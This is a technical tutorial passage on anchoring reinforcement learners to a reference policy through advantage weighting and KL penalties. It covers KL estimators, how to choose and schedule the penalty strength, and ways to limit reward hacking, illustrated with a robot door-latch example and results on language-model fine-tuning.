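| Walker | 1,553.7 | 1,136.9 | 650.5 | 544.4 |

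The weighted update made fine-tuning steadier but usually slower. In the kitchen task, it helped the conservative policy, which otherwise collapsed, but held back the SMAC policy, which didn't need the protection. The experiment used AWR's update instead of the 2020 AWAC algorithm, so it tests weighting in general more than AWAC. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that no fine-tuning method is best in every environment, and treats the choice as one to test for each task.

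Advantage weighting is still used as a cautious intermediate step. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), a large robot model, is first trained on demonstrations and then run on practice attempts. An AWR-style loss refines the policy offline on the resulting successes and failures before online reinforcement learning starts. Going online immediately could mean repeating the same failures many times.

Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, aim for the same target policy but consider weighting the loss unstable. Their method trains on every recorded action with equal weight and gives the network the action's advantage as an extra input, so that engineers can later request an action with a high advantage. In a simple implementation, the request had little effect. Changing it from low to high altered the action less than half as much as changing the random noise did.

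Zhou and Levine therefore train one policy without the advantage input and a second network that learns only how the advantage changes it. They also train on extra actions sampled from the first policy and scored by the critic. Their policies produce an action by gradually refining random noise. At each step, Zhou and Levine add $w$ times the difference between the directions for a high and a low requested advantage. If the network responds accurately to the requested advantage, the resulting policy is exactly $\pi_D \exp(A/\beta)$, with β inversely proportional to $w$. Engineers can then change the anchor's strength without retraining, which AWAC doesn't allow. Zhou and Levine report better results than earlier methods on 26 long tasks with rare rewards, all learned from fixed datasets. However, the method needs an explicit model of the recorded behavior, which AWAC was designed to avoid.

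## Penalizing divergence from a reference policy

A KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy keeps the same anchor throughout training, whereas AWAC's anchor changes as the learner trains. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective also has a simple formula.

### The best policy for a single decision

Take a task with one decision, where the robot chooses an action, receives a reward $r(a)$ and stops. The anchored objective is

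$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

and the policy that maximizes it is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a) \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a) \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

This has the same form as AWAC's target policy, with the reference in place of the buffer. It can be proved without Lagrange multipliers. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $r(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} + \beta \log Z$. After substituting this for the reward, the reference cancels out of the objective:

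$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on the learner's policy, and it is zero only when that policy equals $\pi^*$. Any other policy scores lower than $\pi^*$ by β times its divergence from $\pi^*$.

In the worn-latch example with β = 0.3, $Z$ is 7.57, and the best policy lifts 37% of the time and scores 0.3 × ln 7.57 ≈ 0.61. The clone scores 0.55, a policy that lifts half of the time scores 0.60, and one that always lifts scores 0.31.

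*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as Bayesian inference. The reference policy is the prior belief about good actions, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the updated belief. This view explains why the anchored policy keeps some variety, while maximizing reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring action.

### Many steps

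The probability of a whole attempt $\tau$ is the product of the learner's choices and the environment's responses:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(s_1) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The environment responds the same way to the learner and the reference, so its terms cancel in the ratio $p_\pi(\tau)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)$. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore a sum with one term per action, and the divergence between whole attempts is the sum of the per-state divergences, averaged over the states the learner visits.

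The penalty depends on how often the learner departs from the reference as well as how far. If the learner always lifts the lever where the clone would lift it 10% of the time, that one decision adds 2.30 to the divergence. If a robot moves slightly differently from the clone throughout, with a divergence of 0.05 per step, the total reaches 2.5 over fifty steps. A KL penalty can therefore penalize a harmless difference in style more than a single decisive change of plan.

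To choose well, the learner has to take later penalties into account. Rudner and colleagues do this with a modified version of the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that follow:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

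$Q(s,a)$ leaves out the penalty in the current state but includes all later ones, discounted like rewards. The single-decision solution then applies in each state, with $Q$ in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s) \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s) \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

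For example, suppose one route leads to a state where the robot must hold on to the handle to open the door, and the clone does so only 10% of the time. An ordinary learner would always hold on, so the state would be worth 1. With β = 0.3, the anchored learner holds on 76% of the time, and the state is worth only 0.39 after the penalty. At an earlier fork, the anchored learner may therefore prefer a less reliable route on which it can keep acting like the clone, even if the clone has no preference at the fork itself.

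### Where the penalty goes

A robot learner with a policy and a critic should include the penalty in training both. Rudner and colleagues subtract the next state's penalty from the critic's target and add the current state's penalty to the policy's loss. If the penalty were only in the policy's loss, training would not account for departures from the reference policy that the learner will have to make later.

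When both policies are Gaussian, the formula in the section on training the reference policy gives the exact divergence, which becomes very large if the clone's variance shrinks toward zero. When there are only a few possible actions, a program can compute the exact divergence by summing over them.

Neither method can give the divergence over whole texts, because a language model with a vocabulary of $V$ word fragments, or *tokens*, can write $V^T$ different texts of length $T$. Engineers estimate the divergence from the texts the model happens to write. The simplest way is to subtract

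$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

from the reward at each step. On average over the learner's actions, this equals β times the KL divergence, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximize the adjusted reward. The alternative is to add an estimate of the divergence to the training loss and differentiate it, which often gives the wrong gradient.

### Three estimators

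Three estimators are in common use, and two of them come from an informal blog post by John Schulman. With $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)/\pi(a)$ for the sampled action, they are

$$K_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho)^2, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

Consider a learner that lifts half of the time and a clone that lifts 10% of the time. The true divergence is 0.51.

| Sampled action | K1 | K2 | K3 |
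|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Press | −0.59 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

K1 is correct on average but very noisy, and it can be negative even though the divergence can't. K2 is wrong on average. K3 is correct on average and varies less than K1, so it looks like the best choice.

Training uses the gradient, however, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. When the policy changes, the estimate for each action changes, and so does how often the learner samples each action. The full gradient for an estimator $k$ with the right average includes both effects:

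$$\nabla \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla k\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[k\, \nabla \log \pi(a)\right]$$

Putting the estimator $k$ in the loss gives only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]$, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled actions as fixed, while putting it in the reward gives only $\mathbb{E}[k\, \nabla \log \pi(a)]$. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that several open-source projects and published algorithms differentiate the estimator directly and so don't enforce the intended penalty.

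In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, with K1 and K3 in each position. The last column of the table gives their results. The middle column gives the slope of the penalty in the lever example, which is how fast the penalty appears to grow as lifting becomes more likely. The correct slope is 2.20.

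| Estimator and position | Slope in the lever example | Language model training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K2 in the loss | 2.20 | Not tested |
| K3 in the reward | 0.60 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 1.60 | Stable |

K1 in the loss adds only zero-mean noise to the gradient, so it doesn't anchor the learner to the reference policy. K2 in the loss gives the correct gradient even though its average isn't the KL divergence, and *EMA Policy Gradient* also derives this result. Using K3 in both the reward and the loss would give the correct gradient, because its slopes in the two positions add up to the true slope of 2.20.

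Training with K3 in the reward collapsed at every anchor strength that Shah and colleagues tried, which they attribute to K3's high bias and variance. The lever example suggests a more specific mechanism. When the learner lifts 90% of the time, K3 is 1.3 for lifting and 5.8 for pressing, so the penalty discourages pressing, even though the clone would press. In this example, the penalty pushes the learner away from the reference once it lifts more than about 73% of the time.

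K3 in the loss is common because GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models, popularized it. For a single decision, its gradient is that of forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. It still pulls the learner toward the reference, but the best policy is different:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{c - r(a)}$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.3, a learner with the worn latch would end up lifting 52% of the time instead of 37%. An engineer who chose β from the reverse-KL formula would get a weaker anchor than intended.

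### How much the bias matters

When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the correct gradient and K3 in the loss gave about the same reward at the same divergence. They suggest that this is because the learner stayed near the reference, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. When an 8-billion-parameter model had to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but K3 in the loss made little progress.

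Shah and colleagues also found that K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss in ordinary training, on all their tests. At β = 0.05, the relative improvement averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for one model, and 16% and 4% for the other. The models hadn't trained for the science questions. These results don't directly conflict with Tang and Munos's, because Tang and Munos compared training reward at a given divergence, while Shah and colleagues compared accuracy on separate tests. K1 in the reward is the safer default, since no experiment here favors K3 in the loss.

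A loss that treats each token separately introduces a further error. An early token affects which tokens follow and how far they depart from the reference, but the loss doesn't attribute those later penalties to it. Tang and Munos correct this by multiplying each token's gradient by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onward. Putting K1 in the reward does the same when the learning algorithm credits an action with all later rewards. In the imitation experiment, gradients that accounted for later tokens reduced the divergence faster than the best token-by-token loss.

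All of these results, except for a few runs by Shah and colleagues, assume that the current policy generated the text. In practice, a slightly older version $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ often generated it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open language model, corrects for this by multiplying K3 by $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. Because this ratio depends on the current policy, differentiating the product also recovers the missing part of the gradient. Without the correction, a token with probability 0.9 under the reference and 0.001 under the current policy gets a weight of 900 in the update, and such weights have no upper limit. The correction gives the right gradient for each token's divergence but not for the divergence of the whole text.

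Another fix, proposed in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, is to report the value of K3 but train with the gradient of K2. K2 also worked best in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), where it was the only one of the three estimators that gave stable learning for language models that refine a whole passage at once.

### Language models trained on demonstrations

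*OpenRLHF* (2024) describes the standard recipe for chatbots. The reference policy is a language model fine-tuned on answers that people wrote, and the learner starts as a copy of it. A separate *reward model* learns to score answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the learner to maximize that score minus the KL penalty.

The reward model scores only complete answers, but the penalty applies to every token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) adds the score to the reward for the last token and uses β = 0.05. For a three-token answer with a score of 2.0, the calculation is:

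| Token | Log-ratio | Penalty | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.010 | – | −0.010 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.005 | – | 0.005 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.075 | 2.0 | 1.925 |

The second token earns a small bonus because the learner gave it a lower probability than the reference did.

The reference can also be a model that wasn't cloned from demonstrations. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) penalized divergence from the original language model, which had only learned to predict ordinary text. The penalty was meant to keep the output varied and within the range where the reward model was valid. In one task, human judges scored only the style of a continuation, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. Shah and colleagues also used the initial model as the reference, so their results are more relevant to estimators than to the value of demonstrations. *Reinforcement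 Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the reference can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. If engineers keep replacing it with newer checkpoints, the anchor drifts, as it does in AWAC.

The penalty is summed over tokens, so it restrains changes to long passages much more than changes to brief decisions. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) analyzes a model that writes a solution of several hundred tokens, decides whether to stop, and perhaps tries again. Changing how the model writes solutions incurs a penalty roughly proportional to their length, while changing when it stops incurs a small, fixed one.

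A critic can also learn, token by token, the Bellman values as modified by the KL penalty. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) did this for summarization and dialogue. At the same divergence from the reference policy, the method earned about the same reward as PPO, the usual algorithm for this kind of training.

### What the anchor can cost

Since the penalty pulls the learner away from the policy with the highest reward, it could leave the learner with a poor one. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* bounds this loss. Suppose the expert's expected return is within $\varepsilon_E$ of the best possible, and the learner's anchored score is within $\varepsilon_{RL}$ of the best anchored score. Then the learner's return falls short of the best possible by at most

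$$\varepsilon_E + \varepsilon_{RL} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi_{\mathrm{expert}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The learner could have adopted the expert's policy, whose anchored score is its return minus β times its divergence from the clone. The learner's anchored score is at most $\varepsilon_{RL}$ lower than the expert's, and its actual return is at least as high as its anchored score because the penalty is never negative. Adding the expert's own shortfall gives the bound.

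The bound depends only on the expert's divergence from the clone, not on the best policy's. Behavior cloning minimizes this divergence, so a better clone reduces the most that the anchor can hurt performance.

More demonstrations also allow a stronger anchor. If the expert's divergence from the clone is 2 and the designers accept a loss of 0.05 from the anchor, they can set β to 0.025. Collecting ten times as many demonstrations lowers the bound on the divergence about tenfold. If the divergence itself falls to 0.2, they can raise β to 0.25 with the same guarantee.

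### Why a stronger anchor needs fewer trials

Errors in the estimated values affect a strongly anchored policy less. If the learner overestimates one action's value by 0.1, the odds of choosing that action are 55 times too high at β = 0.025, but only 1.5 times too high at β = 0.25.

The single-decision result gives a rough idea of how many trials this saves. A policy's loss is β times its divergence from the best anchored policy. For a small value error $e$, that divergence is proportional to $(e/\beta)^2$, so the loss is proportional to $e^2/\beta$. To keep the loss below ε, the error must be below about $\sqrt{\beta\varepsilon}$. The error of an average is proportional to one over the square root of the number of samples, so this takes on the order of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ trials. Without an anchor, the loss can be proportional to $e$, and the same reasoning gives on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$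 trials.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves this rate for a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its algorithm needs

$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\beta\, \varepsilon}$$

attempts to solve the anchored problem. With $N$ demonstrations, the clone's divergence is of order $SAH/N$, so β can be of order $N\varepsilon/(SAH)$. Substituting this gives the central result:

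$$\frac{H^6 S^3 A^2}{N \varepsilon^2}$$

Halving the permitted loss therefore quadruples the bound on the number of attempts. A similar result holds for larger problems where rewards and transitions are linear in a known set of features.

The reduction in attempts also depends on how the learner explores. The paper's algorithm plans with optimistic estimates of uncertain values and, at a randomly chosen step in most attempts, takes the action whose value is least certain. An earlier algorithm for the same anchored problem needed on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ attempts however large β was.

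The theorem requires an expert that falls short of the best policy by at most half of the permitted loss ε. If the person opens the door 20 percentage points less often than the best policy would, the theorem can at best guarantee a learner within 40 points of that policy, however many demonstrations there are. The learner may still do better than this guarantee. A later section examines how a weak demonstrator limits the learner.

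The same rate holds when the reward comes from human comparisons, as it does for chatbots. The clone produces pairs of attempts, people say which they prefer, and a reward model learns from their answers. The anchor then keeps the learner near the kind of behavior that people compared. The proof requires enough demonstrations and comparisons, and it assumes that preferences depend on the true reward through a known formula. It doesn't cover reward models that can't represent what people want.

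### Choosing an anchor

The three anchors differ most in where they act and what they need. The entries for advantage weighting describe AWAC.

| | Imitation loss | Advantage weighting | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| States on which it acts | States in the demonstrations | States in the buffer, including the learner's own | All states the learner visits |
| Density of the demonstrator's actions | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, usually from a clone |
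| Critic | Needed only for filtering or Q-learning | Needed | Optional |
| Rewards in the recordings | Needed only if a critic trains on them | Needed | Not needed |
| Can it exclude an action? | A margin loss can keep an action from being chosen in recorded states | It never trains directly on actions missing from the buffer, but practice can add them | Yes, if the reference gives the action probability zero |
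| When to choose it | The reward is sound, and the learner needs help along a path the recordings cover | The recordings vary in quality, include rewards, and support a reliable critic | The learner must stay near the demonstrator in new states, and the reference is sensible there |

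## Setting and releasing the strength of the anchor

The right anchor strength depends on how accurate the reward is, which designers seldom know when they choose β. Even a task with one decision and three actions shows how much the choice of β matters.

### The same β under two rewards

Suppose the reference presses the lever 90% of the time, lifts it 9.9% of the time and rattles the hinge sensor 0.1% of the time. Pressing has a true reward of 1, lifting 2 and rattling 0. The proxy reward is right about pressing and lifting but gives 6 for rattling. The reference earns 1.098 in true reward. Multiplying its probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaling, as in the previous section, gives the best anchored policy at each strength:

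| β | Press (usual) | Lift (better) | Rattle (exploit) | KL | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.837 | 0.152 | 0.011 | 0.03 | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.803 | 0.172 | 0.025 | 0.08 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.204 | 0.113 | 0.49 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.437 | 0.182 | 0.381 | 2.06 | 3.09 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.931 | 6.21 | 5.69 | 0.10 |

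The best setting is near 1.5, and it gains only 0.05 over the reference, although always lifting would earn 2. The proxy reward rises throughout the table, so it doesn't show where the true reward began to fall.

The collapse between 1 and 0.5 follows from a ratio that He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on training image generators, derive from the same formula:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

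A rarer action becomes more likely than the usual one when β falls below its extra reward divided by the logarithm of how many times rarer it is. This threshold is 5/ln 900, or about 0.74, for rattling and 1/ln 9.1, or about 0.45, for lifting. As β is lowered, the rattling exploit therefore becomes more likely than the usual action before lifting does, and no value of β makes lifting the most likely action.

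Now suppose the designers repair the sensor, so that the proxy reward for rattling is 0.

| β | Press | Lift | Rattle | KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.846 | 0.153 | 0.0006 | 0.01 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.823 | 0.176 | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.770 | 0.230 | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.552 | 0.448 | 0.0001 | 0.41 | 1.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.143 | 0.857 | under 0.0001 | 1.59 | 1.86 |

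A β of 0.5 is too low for the learner with the faulty sensor, ruining its performance, and too high for the learner with the repaired one. The KL divergence alone isn't enough to choose the right strength either. The first learner is slightly worse than the reference at a KL of 0.49, while the second is about a third better at a KL of 0.41.

Both tables show where training ends if it runs long enough. A short trial can make a weak anchor look safe, because there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 attempts sampled from the reference rattles the sensor.

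### Sweeping β and measuring the true reward

The most dependable way to set β is to train at several values, spaced by factors of two or three, and compare the results on a measure of true reward that was not used in training. In the door example, a person could watch a few hundred attempts at each β and record whether the door really opened.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) built a test bed for such comparisons. Language models summarize Reddit posts, and a large "gold" reward model stands in for the true reward. A second reward model, trained on the gold model's preferences, serves as the proxy. They compared six values of β between 0.03 and 0.08 for a learner with 1 billion parameters.

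A sweep judged by the training score tends to pick too small a β. He and colleagues trained an image generator to draw one to nine objects and then asked it for ten or eleven:

| β | Trained task | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| 0 | 77% | 28% | 15% |

Lowering the KL penalty coefficient from 0.04 to 0.01 improved scores everywhere. Removing the penalty entirely added another 21 points on the trained task but almost nothing on the new counts.

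Values of β from other projects are a poor guide. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains a model to find items on a computer screen, found performance highly sensitive to β. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different subjects need different strengths, and that mathematics can do best with a weak penalty or none. The right β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

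### Holding the divergence at a target

A controller avoids the problem of units by holding the KL divergence at a target and adjusting β. In the faulty-sensor example, doubling the proxy rewards at β = 1 would raise the exploit's share from 11% to 93%. But a controller with a target KL of 0.49 would raise β to 2, leaving the policy unchanged.

The simplest version appears in *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters:

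$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t \exp\big(\eta\,(\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}})\big)$$

Here η sets how fast β responds, and β must stay between two limits. With η = 0.1, a target of 5 and a measured divergence of 8, β rises by 35% at the next update.

This rule reacts only to the current error. *Pixelis* (2026), a project on visual reasoning, also takes account of the accumulated error and of how fast the error is changing, as industrial controllers do. It aims for 0.15 per token, with an acceptable range of 0.10 to 0.20, and multiplies β at each step by

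$$1 + 0.30\,e_t + 0.05\,I_t + 0.10\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

where $e_t$ is the smoothed KL minus the target and $I_t$ is the running sum of these errors, limited to ±5. If the smoothed KL jumps from 0.15 to 0.25, β rises by 4.5% at the first step. The last term stays off for 100 steps, because the first measurements can make it jerk. *Pixelis* reports less overshoot than with a purely proportional rule, but the gains come from tuning at one model size.

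Other work adjusts the strength for similar reasons. *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (2026) found that the same fixed setting led to different amounts of departure from the reference in different domains, because the critics' gradients differed in scale. It estimates the divergence from the average squared size of its sampled refinements, which is 1 per dimension under the reference. An average of 1.2 corresponds to a KL of about 0.1 per dimension if the critic is roughly linear nearby. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model learns from a signal based on how training changed a teacher. The signal's scale depends on the teacher's own reward and β, which nobody can recover from the finished models. The controller therefore follows the sign of the average training signal and has no KL target.

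The designers still have to choose the target. A target of 0.08 would give a true reward of 1.15 with the faulty sensor and about 1.24 with the repaired one, which is safe but far below the 1.86 that a weaker anchor allows. If the learner runs out of improvements that raise the true reward, its divergence stays under the target and the controller keeps lowering β, until eventually the penalty is too weak to deter exploits. The lower limit on β should therefore be a value that the designers would accept as a fixed setting.

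### Letting the anchor fade

A schedule lowers β during training, on the assumption that the learner needs less help later. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, point out that the rate is hard to choose. Lowering β too fast removes guidance the learner still needs, while lowering it too slowly lets a mediocre reference hold the learner back.

With the faulty sensor, every schedule that ends with β near zero leads to the exploit. Lowering β from 2 to 1 reduces the true reward from 1.14 to 1.09, and lowering it again to 0.5 reduces the reward to 0.10.

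Measured progress can instead determine how fast the anchor is released, as *EaDex* does with a robot hand's contact with the object. But progress has to be measured by the true reward. A rule that lowers β whenever the proxy reward improves would speed up the release at the wrong time, since the proxy rises from 1.30 to 5.69 as the exploit takes over.

A safer rule is to cut β by a quarter, train until the learner settles, and return to the previous checkpoint and strength if the true reward has dropped. Starting from β = 2, the true reward is 1.140, then 1.147 at β = 1.5 and 1.127 at β = 1.125, so the designers would return to 1.5. These differences are so small that the designers would need roughly 8,000 measured attempts at each strength to have an 80% chance of telling the last two apart. If people can recognize the exploit when they see it, the designers can count how often it occurs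 instead. Its frequency rises from 2.5% to 6.9%, and 400 attempts are enough to detect that.

Rana and colleagues release control state by state. They use a hand-written controller instead of demonstrations, and the robot draws its action from a combination of the controller's and the learner's distributions, each weighted by its certainty. If the controller's variance is 0.01 and the learner's is 0.09, the controller's mean gets 90% of the weight. Once the learner's variance falls to 0.001, the controller's share drops to 9%. The learner's variance comes from an ensemble of policies, so it tends to stay high in unfamiliar states, and the controller takes over there even late in training. But the variance can also be low when the learner is wrong, because policies that have all learned to rattle the sensor will agree.

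### Penalizing only suspect samples

A uniform penalty discourages lifting as well as rattling. If the designers could tell which samples had a false reward, they could penalize only those. In the example, if the penalty applies only when the robot rattles the sensor, the best policy at β = 1.5 lifts 99.5% of the time and earns 1.99, compared with 1.15 under the uniform penalty. If the designers fail to detect the rattling, no penalty applies and the true reward falls to zero.

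He and colleagues detect suspect images by comparing reward models. For each image, they compute the share of the batch that it outscores on the training reward, then subtract the average share that it outscores on two other reward models. For example, an image that outscores 95% of the batch at rendering legible text but only 20% and 30% on the other two rewards gets a value of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The penalty applies to the roughly 10% of images with the highest values. The method also moves the reference to the current policy whenever the KL passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps if it doesn't.

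Only the rows for the full method in the comparison below include a third component, a bonus for variety. "Quality" is an estimate of human preference from a separate model that was not used in training.

| Training | Text task: score | Text task: quality | Composition task: score | Composition task: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
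| Penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Penalty on suspects, β = 0.04 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Full method, β = 0.04 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective penalty recovered nearly all of the task score that the uniform penalty lost, but it protected quality less well. On the composition task, even the full method finished with lower quality than the original model, so the claim that it avoids reward hacking without any sacrifice is somewhat too strong. The selective rows also combine the detector with the moving reference, so they don't show how much each contributed. The detector can work only if the other reward models don't share the flaw.

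*GuirlVG* adjusts the penalty using only the reward, multiplying β by the sample's reward as a fraction of the maximum, so the highest-scoring answers face the strongest penalty. This makes sense if higher scores deserve more suspicion, but it also penalizes real successes the most.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects in the opposite direction and anchors the learner only to the reference's correct answers. Suppose the reference solves a problem by one method 30% of the time, by another 10% of the time, and fails the other 60%. Its correct answers are split 75 to 25 between the two methods. A learner that is always right and keeps that split incurs no penalty, whereas the ordinary reverse KL would be 0.92. The penalty applies only if the learner drops one of the working methods. The method needs a reliable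 checker to identify correct answers.

### Moving the reference

A fixed reference can stall a long training run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), on prolonged training of reasoning models, found that the KL term came to dominate the loss and that the updates shrank. Its remedy is to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the learner and reset the optimizer's state.

Other methods differ in when they update the reference or apply the penalty. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates the reference at regular intervals while rewarding shorter reasoning, so that the model doesn't suddenly learn to stop reasoning. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a moving average of the learner as the reference, which avoids jumps. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) resets the reference and applies a penalty only late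 in training, when the model has to reason almost entirely in the target language. Removing both steps lowered performance substantially.

In theory, resetting the reference policy only weakens the anchor, as turnover in AWAC's buffer does. If each round of training reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds at strength β produce the same policy as one round at β/$k$. In the faulty-sensor example, two rounds at β = 2 give the policy in the row for β = 1, and four give the policy in the row for β = 0.5, where the exploit has 93% of the probability.

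Ackermann and colleagues tested this equivalence on the summarization task, with resets every 200 steps at β = 0.3 against a fixed reference at β = 0.06. By step 1,200 the two learners had similar proxy rewards, as the theory predicts. But the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. No fixed β matched it, and neither did a schedule that kept the original reference and used β/$i$ in round $i$, although the schedule beat every constant value they compared it with. The win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by the gold model, were:

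| Learner | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They explain this by how training proceeds after each reset. The gradient's size jumps and the proxy reward climbs. Once the reward levels off, continued training shrinks the gradient, and the learner settles where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward. The reward model's error on the learner's answers also falls, so the next round begins with a more accurate reward. The new reference keeps the learner near that region, which a weaker penalty toward the original reference would not do.

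The underlying argument is that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the proxy reward. If the proxy reward changes greatly between two nearly identical answers, while the true reward changes only gradually, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, so it applies to text only by analogy, although the measured errors fit the argument. The proof also does not cover wide, flat regions where the proxy is wrong everywhere, as when a hinge sensor is stuck on "open".

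If flatness is what helps, training can aim for it directly. *Gradient regularization* maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \gamma \left\| \nabla J \right\|^2$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength. Ackermann and colleagues compute the gradient, shift the parameters a small distance along it, compute it again, and use the difference to estimate the gradient of the penalty. On a set of general instructions, this beat a KL penalty at all three model sizes, with win rates of 18.5% against 16.9%, 29.2% against 27.6%, and 59.2% against 52.8%. Resets had no consistent advantage over the KL penalty there, so their large gains on summaries may not carry over to other tasks.

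Gradient regularization and reference resets both loosen the tie to the demonstrator. Gradient regularization uses no reference policy, and a reset makes the learner's current policy the new reference. If the learner has begun to rattle the sensor by then, the penalty will discourage it from stopping. Designers who use resets should therefore make a checkpoint the reference only after measuring its true reward.

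### Recipes without a penalty

Several language-model recipes have dropped the KL penalty. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning models, omits it because the policy moved far from the reference anyway, and the penalty didn't justify keeping a second model in memory to compute it. *Sharing is Caring* (2025) set the penalty's weight β to zero because early experiments ran more efficiently that way. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models, removed the penalty to allow less restricted updates and reports no resulting instability or over-optimization. It describes the omission as common practice and cites two earlier recipes, GLM-4.5 and DAPO.

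These recipes mostly use rewards that a program can check, such as whether a math answer is correct, so they are closer to the example with the repaired sensor than to the one with the faulty sensor. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty changed a small model's average accuracy by less than one percentage point under each of three training methods.

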